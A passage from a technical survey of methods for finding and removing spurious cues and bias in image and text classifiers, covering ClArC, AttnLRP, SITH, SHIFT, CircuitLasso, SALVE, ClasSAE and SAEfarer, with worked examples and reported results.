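The first step is to find an artefact. Anders and colleagues clustered LRP heatmaps for every class in ImageNet, as SpRAy does, and added a score for how clearly the clusters separate. They checked 103 classes by hand and found that a high score was a good sign of an artefact, but a low score did not rule one out. They found watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles. For swimming trunks, however, the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures. The artefact, men's bare upper bodies, came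 third out of 32, so a person still has to inspect the clusters.

The researchers then collect pictures of one class with and without the artefact and train a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups using the values in a hidden layer. As in TCAV, the linear classifier's weights give the direction. Researchers can use this direction in two ways.

The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining of the network. It moves every picture's hidden values along the direction until they match the average of the clean pictures:

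**a**′ = **a** − (**v** · **a** − **v** · **z**) **v**

Here **a** is the list of hidden values, **v** is the direction, scaled to length one, and **z** is the average list for clean pictures. If **v** is (0.6, 0.8), **a** is (2, 1) and **v** · **z** is 0.5, then **v** · **a** is 2, so the method subtracts 1.5 times **v** and gets (1.1, −0.2). The dot product of **v** with this new list is 0.5, the same as the average for clean pictures. Ravfogel and colleagues' projection would have made it zero, which might be an unusual value for the layers above.

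The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to training pictures of other classes and continues training the network. It can add the artefact as an actual watermark or by shifting the hidden values along the direction. The artefact then no longer predicts one class, so the network learns to rely on other evidence, as with CAIPI's counterexamples. The extra training takes more computation but lets the later layers adapt.

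### How well the corrections worked

Anders and colleagues tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. All the networks were about 99% accurate on test digits coloured in the same proportion. When every test digit had that colour, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, because they classified every image as the digit coloured in the original examples. After further training with coloured examples of every digit, accuracy was almost the same on both test sets.

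Results on ImageNet were less consistent. Pasting watermarks into the training pictures clearly helped for Chinese characters on cartons and for a jigsaw pattern, but hardly changed the results for garbage trucks. Where it helped, the networks lost no visible accuracy on ordinary pictures. When retraining used a direction in a hidden layer instead, the network did much better than a comparison network for all four artefacts the researchers examined closely. Simple artefacts with a fixed position were easiest to remove near the input, while complex ones, such as mannequin heads, were easiest to remove in deeper layers.

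Part of this evidence is circular, though. For the tests in hidden layers, Anders and colleagues simulated the artefact by adding the same direction that they had trained the network to ignore. Success shows that the network ignores the direction, but not that the direction corresponds to the artefact. They recognised this and also checked the heatmaps, where the relevance of mannequin heads fell as intended, but the relevance of a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, a small wind instrument, fell only partly.

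The same caution applies to a test of the projective version on ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Colourful plasters occur there only next to harmless moles, so a classifier could treat a plaster as evidence against cancer. Adding the plaster direction in one layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection restored it to 0.96. A good result was likely because the projection cancels the same shift that the researchers had added. Heatmaps for real photographs with plasters are better evidence, although the researchers show only three examples. In these, the correction in a deep layer reduced the relevance of the plaster and increased the relevance of the mole.

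A direction can also include more than its intended artefact. Some pictures of stoles had rounded corners, but all of these showed the same person in the same blue stole. The linear classifier could not separate the corners from the stole using these examples, so the resulting direction described both. In a deep layer, the projection mainly reduced the relevance of the stole.

The side effects were clearest on Adience, a set of face photographs, where the task was to classify people as male or female. Shirt collars were common in pictures of men and rare in pictures of women, and the researchers wanted to stop the network from labelling women with collars as men. They could estimate the collar direction reliably only from pictures of men. That direction also responded to uncovered ears and, in pictures of women, sometimes to long hair or a pearl necklace.

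When the projection was applied in a deep layer, 3.1% of the wrong answers for women became correct and 0.9% of the correct ones became wrong. If the network was as accurate for women as it was overall (94%), about two of every 1,000 women gained a correct label and eight lost one, so this correction appears to have harmed the group it was meant to help. Overall accuracy also fell.

### Correcting only some predictions

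P-ClArC assumes that clean pictures hardly vary along the artefact's direction, so moving them to the average changes them little. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive Model Correction* that this assumption often fails. In the skin photographs, the direction for bright reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, both of which may be useful for diagnosis. Even a perfectly estimated direction can be useful for one class and misleading for another. For example, stripes help a network recognise zebras, but it may also use the stripes on hurdles to recognise horses.

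Their version, R-ClArC, first runs the network normally. If a given condition holds, it applies the projection and runs the remaining layers again. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the artefact, that a separate detector found the artefact, or both. In an animal classifier, for example, the method could suppress stripes when the first prediction is "horse" but not when it is "zebra".

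Bareeva and colleagues tested this on ISIC 2019 with three artefacts: plasters, skin markers and reflections. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and on a test set in which they added a reflection to every picture.

| Network and test pictures | No correction | Every picture corrected | Condition: class | Condition: class and artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
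| ResNet18, reflections | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, reflections | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflections | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

Correcting every picture lowered performance on clean pictures by 16 to 34 percentage points. Anders and colleagues had seen almost no change on clean ImageNet pictures, but they removed one artefact at a time and estimated their directions differently. The harm therefore depends on the setting, and a developer has to measure it each time.

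The conditions prevented most of this loss but limited the benefit. VGG16 gained 36.7 points on pictures with reflections when the correction applied everywhere, but only 7.3 when it required both conditions. The correction does not run if the detector misses the artefact or if the network's first prediction is a class that the developer did not list.

A test with computer-generated pictures of birds shows that applying a correction only when an artefact is detected does not help if the correction itself is poor. The researchers had trained three networks to give the wrong answer whenever a green box was present. For ResNet18, applying the correction only when a detector found the box raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 1.2 points. For the other two networks, no version of the correction improved accuracy on pictures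 with the box.

On real skin photographs with artefacts, EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 83.9% to about 60% under every version of the correction. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 pictures. Some of the lost correct answers may have depended on the artefact. The projection may also have removed useful evidence, which the conditions do not prevent when the artefact is present.

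The direction itself can be estimated more accurately. A linear classifier's direction is chosen to separate two sets as well as possible, so it can reflect adjustments for unrelated noise. A pattern-based direction follows how the hidden values change when the artefact appears. Bareeva and colleagues compared both directions with the actual change after adding a reflection. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.617 for the pattern-based direction and 0.343 for the linear classifier's. Their experiments used the pattern-based direction and still produced the side effects in the table, so better estimation reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

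### Relevance propagation in transformers

Many newer image classifiers are transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from them. An attention head computes a weight and a value for each patch, multiplies them, and adds up the results. The basic LRP rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum with fixed weights. In attention, the weights also depend on the picture, and the rule doesn't cover how to divide relevance between a weight and the value it multiplies.

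Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the operations that cause trouble:

- **Products.** The two factors share the relevance equally. If an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 contribute 2 to the output, and this contribution has a relevance of 2, each factor receives 1.
- **Softmax.** This function turns scores into attention weights. A score *x*ᵢ receives *x*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *R*ⱼ), where *s*ᵢ is its weight and the *R* are the relevances of the weights. Softmax produces equal weights even when all scores are zero, so the rule leaves some relevance unassigned.
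- **Normalisation.** This step rescales the values in a layer. The rule passes the relevance on unchanged, because a more literal calculation would lose more than 99% of it.

To test the heatmaps, the researchers recorded the network's confidence as they replaced patches, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. The score is the area between the two confidence curves. On an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19, SHAP 4.71, integrated gradients 1.54 and random heatmaps 0.01.

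Most of AttnLRP's lead on images over an earlier version of LRP for transformers comes from the gamma rule, which strengthens positive contributions. Adding this rule to the earlier version raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. In the unit with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, a gamma of 1 doubles the positive contribution to 6. The inputs then receive 2.4 and −0.4 instead of 3 and −1, so opposing values are less likely to obscure the heatmap. Gamma still needs careful tuning for image transformers. On language models, which do not need the gamma rule, the new attention rules raised the score on film reviews from 1.72 to 2.50.

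AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden units, so researchers can use it to build feature summaries for transformers. For the language model Phi-1.5, researchers collected the texts that most activated a unit and used AttnLRP to mark the words responsible. One unit responded to words about cold. When they switched it off and strengthened a unit for sweets, the model completed a sentence about where ice bears live by naming a candy store instead of the Arctic. This shows that the units affect the output, but the example is a single sentence, and the researchers made both changes at once.

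*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers lose the relevance due to position because they ignore the part of the network that encodes where each word or patch is. This loss would matter for an artefact such as a watermark that always appears in the same corner.

### From pictures to searchable descriptions

A network with thousands of features has more summaries than people can read. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automating part of the review. SemanticLens passes the example pictures for each feature to a second model, trained on both images and text, which turns them into a vector. Features with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the second model also turns text queries such as "watermark" into vectors in the same space. A developer can then search a classifier for features that match a suspected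 cue, or compare the features of two classifiers, without looking at every picture.

The search can find only cues that the second model represents well. As with TCAV, users also have to think of the query, unless they browse the whole collection. Faint watermarks like those in ImageNet would be a demanding test of both the second model and the user.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, went a step further and described features without any example pictures. They studied CLIP, which represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify a picture without task-specific training by choosing the class whose description has the nearest vector. Their method, SITH, examines the matrix that determines what information each attention head passes on:

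**W** = *σ*₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + *σ*₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

A singular value decomposition splits each attention head into terms. In each term, the head reads information along the direction **u** and writes it along the direction **v**, with a strength set by the singular value *σ*. Each **v** is thus a feature, and setting its *σ* to zero disables it. The researchers analysed 4,096 features from the last four layers of a CLIP model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head.

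SITH describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large dictionary. It adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that match the unexplained part of the direction and resemble those already chosen. For example, it described one direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Because the method uses no images, gaps in an image dataset cannot distort the descriptions. But the preference for similar phrases could make a direction with several meanings look more uniform than it is.

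To correct CLIP on Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the descriptions of the background, then set the corresponding singular values to zero.

| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

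The second row is the control that the FIND experiments lacked. The researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, and accuracy, averaged over five runs, fell slightly. The improvement therefore depended on which directions they removed. The third row uses an older method, TextSpan, which describes whole heads from their outputs on a large set of images. It achieved most of the gain, so the finer descriptions added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 on the worst group.

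Nobody had to read thousands of descriptions, but the researchers already knew that the background was the spurious cue in Waterbirds. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can find the features for a known cue, not whether it can recognise an unexpected one. CLIP is also a general-purpose model, and the background is legitimate evidence when the task is to name a place. A developer would need to use the edited version only for tasks where the background is not legitimate evidence.

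The same procedure barely worked for violence and nudity, where the aim was to make CLIP return safe results even for unsafe queries. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries, while a model trained specifically for this task reached 46.3% and 62.3%. One possible reason is that SITH edits only attention heads. CLIP's other layers, which Gentile and colleagues leave for future work, can still carry the same information.

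## Disabling sparse features in language-model classifiers, 2024 to 2026

People can read all 30 word clouds of a classifier in FIND, but BERT has 768 features before its output layer, and larger language models have thousands of hidden values in each of dozens of layers. Many of these values also have mixed meanings. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) examined single hidden values, called neurons, in the small language model Pythia-70M. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words with capital letters or numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether it helped a classifier recognise a person's gender or profession, so they had no basis for keeping or disabling it.

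The method first uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the hidden values as features with narrower meanings. A program then selects the few dozen features that affect the classifier most, and a person reads only those.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the hidden values of one layer from a small number of active features. Its encoder turns the list of hidden values, **a**, into a list of feature values, **c**. Its decoder then rebuilds **a** as a sum:

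**c** = ReLU(**Ea** + **e**)

**â** = *c*₁**v**₁ + *c*₂**v**₂ + … + **d**

Each **v** is a direction in the layer, and the matching *c* is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts **E**, **e**, **d** and the directions to minimise

‖**a** − **â**‖² + *λ*(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) call the first term the reconstruction loss and the second the sparsity loss. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them. Some autoencoders instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, so they need no sparsity loss.

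An autoencoder has many more features than the layer has hidden values, so it can often reconstruct the same activity from different combinations of features. Suppose a layer has two hidden values, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and it is also 2 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the feature values add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so the sparsity loss is lower when only the third feature is used. If the model produces activity in this direction whenever a text mentions nursing, the third feature will respond to nursing, although neither hidden value does so alone.

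Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders for Pythia-70M, one for the initial word vectors and three for each of its six layers. Each has 64 times as many features as there are hidden values, for a total of more than 600,000 features. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of selected neurons and features from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random sparse features 52.8. Among the 30 with the largest effect on a classifier of biographies, neurons averaged 36.0 and sparse features 81.5. These ratings measure how clear a feature looks to a reader, who may still describe it wrongly.

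The reconstruction also misses between 1% and 15% of the variation in the hidden values, depending on the layer. Marks and colleagues leave this remainder in the network so that the model behaves normally. The reader therefore won't see a cue in the remainder, and disabling features won't remove it.

### How SHIFT selects features

Marks and colleagues call their correction method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, in a setting where gender predicts the training labels perfectly:

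1. Train a linear classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only. Its input is the average of Pythia-70M's hidden values over all the words of a biography, taken from the second-to-last layer. The language model itself stays unchanged.
2. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep those above a threshold. This left 67 features.
3. Have a person judge whether each of these features is relevant to the task. The researchers looked at passages from The Pile, a large general collection of texts, that activated the feature most. They also looked at the words that Pythia-70M became more or less likely to predict when they disabled it. They judged 55 features to be irrelevant.
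4. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the model reads a biography.
5. Optionally, refit the linear classifier on the same biographies.

The effect in step 2 is the change in the classifier's error when one feature is zero:

effect = *m*(text with the feature at zero) − *m*(text)

Here *m* is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for the correct class. If disabling a feature lowers this probability from 90% to 30%, *m* rises from 0.11 to 1.20, and the effect is 1.10.

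Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimate them all together from slopes, which describe how fast *m* changes as a feature changes. A single slope can be misleading when the classifier is already confident. Suppose the feature in this example has a value of 2, and the score for the correct class rises in proportion to it. The slope at 2 gives an estimated effect of only 0.30. Averaging the slopes at ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.8 gives 1.19, which is much closer to the true effect. The researchers used ten points because they found that a single slope underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

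SHIFT uses causal effects to select which features to read. FIND has no such step, so people read every summary. SHIFT also leaves out FIND's comparison with **W**, and its judge considers only relevance, so a relevant feature that supports the wrong class would stay active.

SHIFT's training data are also harder than FIND's. The biographies in FIND included some female surgeons and male nurses, so gender alone did not predict every label. SHIFT's training data contain no male nurses or female professors, which rules out refitting the classifier on balanced groups.

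### Results for professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows the share of people whose gender matches the classifier's answer, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% in that column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
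|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, without refitting | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with refitting | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 sparse features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

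The method in the second row represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the two rows with 55 neurons or features, a program used the balanced data to find the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender.

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also determine a classifier's accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on those who don't. The original classifier was right for 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but for only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT with refitting, accuracy fell by about four points to 95.1% for the first pair of groups and rose by almost 67 points to 91.1% for the second.

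Agreement with gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%, after refitting on the same biased data, which could have restored the bias. The 55 features must therefore have carried most of the gender information that this classifier could easily use.

The choice of features also mattered, since disabling the same number of random sparse features left profession accuracy at 61.8%. Neurons were a poor substitute for sparse features even when the program could use balanced data, because the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender also helped to recognise the profession.

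The researchers judged the features themselves, which made the task easier because they had built the training data around gender. Many of the 67 features also responded just to pronouns or gendered names, and only 12 were worth keeping. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works without knowing the cue in advance. The procedure supports this, because the judge only has to recognise irrelevant features, but this experiment did not test it with people who were unaware of the cue.

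### How much depends on individual words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. The post also reports the effect of disabling only some of the 55 features. Ten of the 55 come from the autoencoder for the word vectors, before the model has combined any words.

| Features disabled, without refitting | Profession | Worst group |
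|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 from the word vectors | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 from later stages | 84% | 58.5% |

Ten features that respond to individual words thus accounted for most of the effect. An even simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts, did as well as SHIFT when a linear classifier was trained on an early layer of Pythia-70M. Accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group. With the later layer that SHIFT used, overall accuracy was only 86.5%.

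This weakens the evidence that sparse features are necessary, but they can still be useful. A developer has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words, and a list of 67 features dominated by pronouns would reveal it. Deletion may also work unusually well here, since across all 28 occupations it narrowed the gender gaps that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured but did not close them. The post recommends tests with cues that no single word reveals, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that only flatters the user.

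### SAEBench and simpler alternatives

Reading features by hand makes it slow to compare one autoencoder with another. SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, automates the experiment under the name spurious correlation removal. A program trains a second linear classifier to detect the unwanted property, such as gender. It then disables a fixed number of the features with the largest effect on that classifier. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

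score = (accuracy after disabling − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

For SHIFT without refitting, the same formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Disabling only the ten word-vector features gives 0.76.

The program needs examples labelled with the unwanted property, so it relies on knowing the cue in advance instead of judging which features are relevant. A high score means the autoencoder keeps the cue and the real evidence in separate features. The score does not measure whether a person reading those features would notice a problem.

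Such comparisons are useful because two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values learn partly different features, so a cue that has its own feature in one may lack one in the other. Gadgil and colleagues therefore combined several autoencoders, which removed spurious correlations better than a single one did. They proved that averaging or adding the reconstructions is equivalent to concatenating the autoencoders' features. An ensemble of eight autoencoders thus has eight times as many features as one, some of them near-duplicates. To reduce the overlap, they also trained autoencoders in sequence, each on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct.

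*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse features work better than a probe, which is a plain linear classifier on the hidden values. The tests covered conditions where interpretable features might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data. Sparse features won on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. They could reveal spurious correlations, but so could simpler methods. The reason to correct a classifier with sparse features is therefore less their accuracy than that people can read them and switch them off.

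### CircuitLasso: selection by regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the estimates of causal effects with a regression called CircuitLasso. For classifiers, they take the sparse features of one layer, average each over the words of a text, and train a linear classifier on the averages. They penalize the size of the weights during training, which pushes most of them to or near zero. A person inspects the features with the largest weights, sets those related to gender to zero, and can then refit the classifier.

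This is close to FIND. The classifier takes the sparse features directly as input, so disabling one has the same effect as setting its column of **W** to zero. SHIFT instead changes the hidden values inside the language model, which the later layers then process.

Yin and colleagues repeated the professor-and-nurse test on Pythia-70M and two larger models, Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters) and Gemma-2-9B (about nine billion). Each cell shows profession accuracy followed by accuracy on the worst group.

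| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Similarity to keywords | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| SHIFT, without refitting | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso, without refitting | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| SHIFT, with refitting | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
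| CircuitLasso, with refitting | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Oracle | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

With refitting, the two methods are within about one point of each other, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The larger gaps without refitting are also uncertain, since the original SHIFT results for Gemma-2-2B (76.0% and 50.0%) were close to CircuitLasso's.

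Refitting was optional for Pythia-70M but essential for the Gemma models. SHIFT removed Gemma-2-2B's reliance on gender before refitting, since the model's answers matched gender in only 51.6% of cases. But the model still misclassified more than a quarter of the people, at similar rates whether or not they fitted the training pattern. The old weights no longer suited the remaining features, and refitting recovered 21 percentage points of accuracy.

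The simple keyword method improved with model size. On Pythia-70M it was about ten points behind the best results, but on Gemma-2-9B it was only 2.2 points behind and tied for the best worst-group accuracy. Someone has to choose 20 words that describe the professions, but nobody has to train an autoencoder or read any features. This test may therefore be too easy on larger models to distinguish between methods.

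CircuitLasso's clearest advantage is speed:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected by SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected by CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| Computing time, SHIFT | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| Computing time, CircuitLasso | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |

The times exclude interpreting the features. For Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso saved about 13 minutes of computing. If a person needs one minute per feature, interpreting the 59 selected features takes about an hour, so the total time falls by much less than the factor of eight for computing alone.

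A large regression weight is also weaker evidence of a feature's importance than a measured effect. When two features nearly always occur together, a penalty of this kind tends to give one of them most of the weight. The other looks unimportant until someone disables the first and refits the classifier. This mattered little here, because the refitted classifiers matched gender in only 50.5% to 52.8% of cases.

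Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, disabled sparse features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. They compared two ways of choosing the features, and neither worked best for every bias. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without impairing name recognition. Choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

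### SALVE: permanent changes to the weights

SHIFT has to run its autoencoders whenever the classifier reads a text. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, instead uses an autoencoder once, to change the classifier's output weights permanently. SALVE has so far been tested only on images, but the calculation would apply to any classifier with a linear output layer:

*w*′ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − *α*|*v*ⱼ|)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of hidden value *j* for class *i*, *v*ⱼ is the entry for that hidden value in the sparse feature's direction, and *α* sets the strength of the change. If the direction is (0.8, 0.1) and *α* = 1, the weights of the first hidden value shrink to 20% and those of the second to 90%. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

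Flovik tested this on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with photographs from ten classes. Suppressing the main feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero but hardly affected the other classes. Two existing techniques, one that edits weights and one that alters hidden values while the model runs, did about as well. On a dataset with 100 classes, the side effects were larger because the classes shared more features.

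Another test, more relevant to spurious cues, involved suppressing a feature that responded to towers in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. This lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches, which the network could also recognise by details such as stained glass. It slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, because the network had treated towers as evidence against them. A developer who had seen only the feature's example pictures would probably not have expected this.

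Flovik measures how much a class depends on a feature by calculating the value of *α* at which suppression brings the class's score, excluding its starting score, to zero. Suppose the two hidden values are 3 and 1, with weights of 1 and 2, so the score is 5. With the direction above, a linear approximation gives *α* = 5 / (0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 2), or about 1.9. But the first weight reaches zero at *α* = 1.25 and cannot fall further, and the second shrinks so slowly that the score reaches zero only at *α* = 10. Flovik therefore treats the approximation as a lower bound and also computes the exact value.

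SALVE is less selective than disabling the sparse feature itself, because it shrinks the weights of every hidden value the feature uses, which also weakens other features that use those values. Flovik's tests show that this can do little harm when each class has its own dominant feature. They do not include a case where the suppressed feature shares hidden values with evidence the classifier should keep.

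### Autoencoders that learn from class labels

An ordinary autoencoder learns without class labels, so developers have to work out afterwards which features belong to which class. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns its features at the same time as a table that assigns each feature to one or more classes, with a limit on the total number of assignments. For each training example, it computes the share of active features that the table assigns to the correct class. If a picture of a Siamese cat activates eight features and the table assigns six of them to that class, the share is 0.75. Training rewards a high share as well as an accurate reconstruction, so the features and the table adapt to each other.

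Stępień and colleagues tested ClasSAE on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet pictures, with 16,384 features and 1,000 classes. They classified new pictures by choosing the class with the highest share. Their recommended version was 78.9% accurate, compared with 76.0% for the best ordinary autoencoder with classes assigned after training. With randomly shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.1%, as expected from guessing.

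The extra requirement made the reconstruction worse. The recommended version explained 91.0% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, compared with 97.3% for an autoencoder that limited its active features in the same way. Training took about an hour instead of less than ten minutes.

ClasSAE also spread each class over more features. Stępień and colleagues measured this with targeted probe perturbation, another test from SAEBench. The test disables the features for one class and checks whether that class's classifier loses more accuracy than the classifiers for other classes.

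| Features disabled per class | Ordinary autoencoder with the same limit | ClasSAE, recommended version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.266 | 0.479 |
| 600 | 0.051 | 0.517 |

ClasSAE was better when the program could disable hundreds of features, but much worse when it could disable only 20. Few people will read 600 summaries to correct one class, so ClasSAE suits automatic editing more than human review.

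The class labels do not help developers find spurious cues. If every X-ray of one class has a hospital tag, a feature for the tag fits that class perfectly, and training would lead ClasSAE to assign it there. To separate the tag from the real evidence, a developer would have to know about it already and label it.

### A viewer for text classifiers, and the work left to people

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer, a viewer that helps people decide which features to read. They demonstrated it on a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. Their autoencoder turns the model's 768 hidden values for each word or part of a word into 6,144 features, at most eight of which can be active at a time.

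SAEfarer ranks features by the classifier's results on the texts that activate them. For example, to investigate why the model labels science texts as business, a user can rank features by the share of their activating texts that show this error. For each feature, the viewer shows example passages, the model's right and wrong answers, and how the probability of each class varies with the feature's value. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature.

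Such a ranking finds features that accompany errors but may not cause them. It also counts weak activations the same as strong ones, although weak activations are often less consistent in meaning. SHIFT's effects are better evidence of what the classifier uses. But an effect averaged over mostly correct training examples may overlook a feature that matters only in a few errors, and the viewer is designed to find such features.

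Five PhD students who worked on interpretability used SAEfarer for 30 minutes each. They found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Most wanted to see all the features a given text activates, and some found features they could not interpret or whose behaviour they could not reproduce with their own examples. They also asked for whole articles instead of short passages, because they sometimes could not tell whether the model or the original label was wrong. Nobody disabled any features, so the study does not show whether the viewer leads to better corrections.

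Selecting which features a person reads can keep human effort from growing in proportion to the size of the language model. At one minute per feature, a person would need half an hour for a network in FIND, 102 hours for the 6,144 features in SAEfarer, and more than 10,000 hours for all the features of Pythia-70M. SHIFT selects 67 features for Pythia-70M, which would take just over an hour to read. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the number of features SHIFT selected rose only from 49 to 71 while the language model became more than 100 times larger.

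The time a reader needs therefore depends mainly on the selection threshold. A low threshold again leaves too many features to read, while a high one can hide a cue whose influence is spread over many weak features, like the evidence in Wong and colleagues' sentiment classifier. Gender in the professor-and-nurse task was easier to detect because a few features for pronouns and names encoded most of the gender information.

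## Does a summary describe its feature correctly? Evidence from 2021 to 2026

Reading a few dozen selected features helps only if their summaries are accurate. A summary can consist of real examples and still mislead in three ways:

- It shows only the strongest examples, and weaker activations follow a different pattern.
- The feature has several meanings, and the summary shows just one of them.
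- The summary fits the dataset it came from, but the feature responds to something else in other data.

Suppose a feature in a surgeon-or-nurse classifier is active in 400 biographies:

| Value of the feature | Number of biographies | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 | 10 | Heart surgery |
| About 5 | 90 | Other operations |
| About 2 | 300 | The phrase "his practice" |

A person who reads the top ten texts would call this a feature for heart surgery and keep it. Those ten texts account for only 8% of the feature's total value, while "his practice" accounts for 53%. If each unit of the feature adds 0.5 to the evidence for surgeon, the phrase adds 1.0 in each of 300 biographies. FIND's word clouds suffer less from this problem because they draw on many more texts, but they still print the phrases with the highest values in the largest type.

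Features with several meanings are common, probably because networks must represent more patterns than they have units. If the top pictures for VGG-16's watermark channel all showed puma whiskers, a developer would not learn from them that the channel also responds to watermarks. Grouping the examples before summarising them makes a summary less likely to miss a meaning, as does relevance maximisation, which gives each class its own summary.

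### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to find out what single neurons in BERT's final layer respond to. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values.

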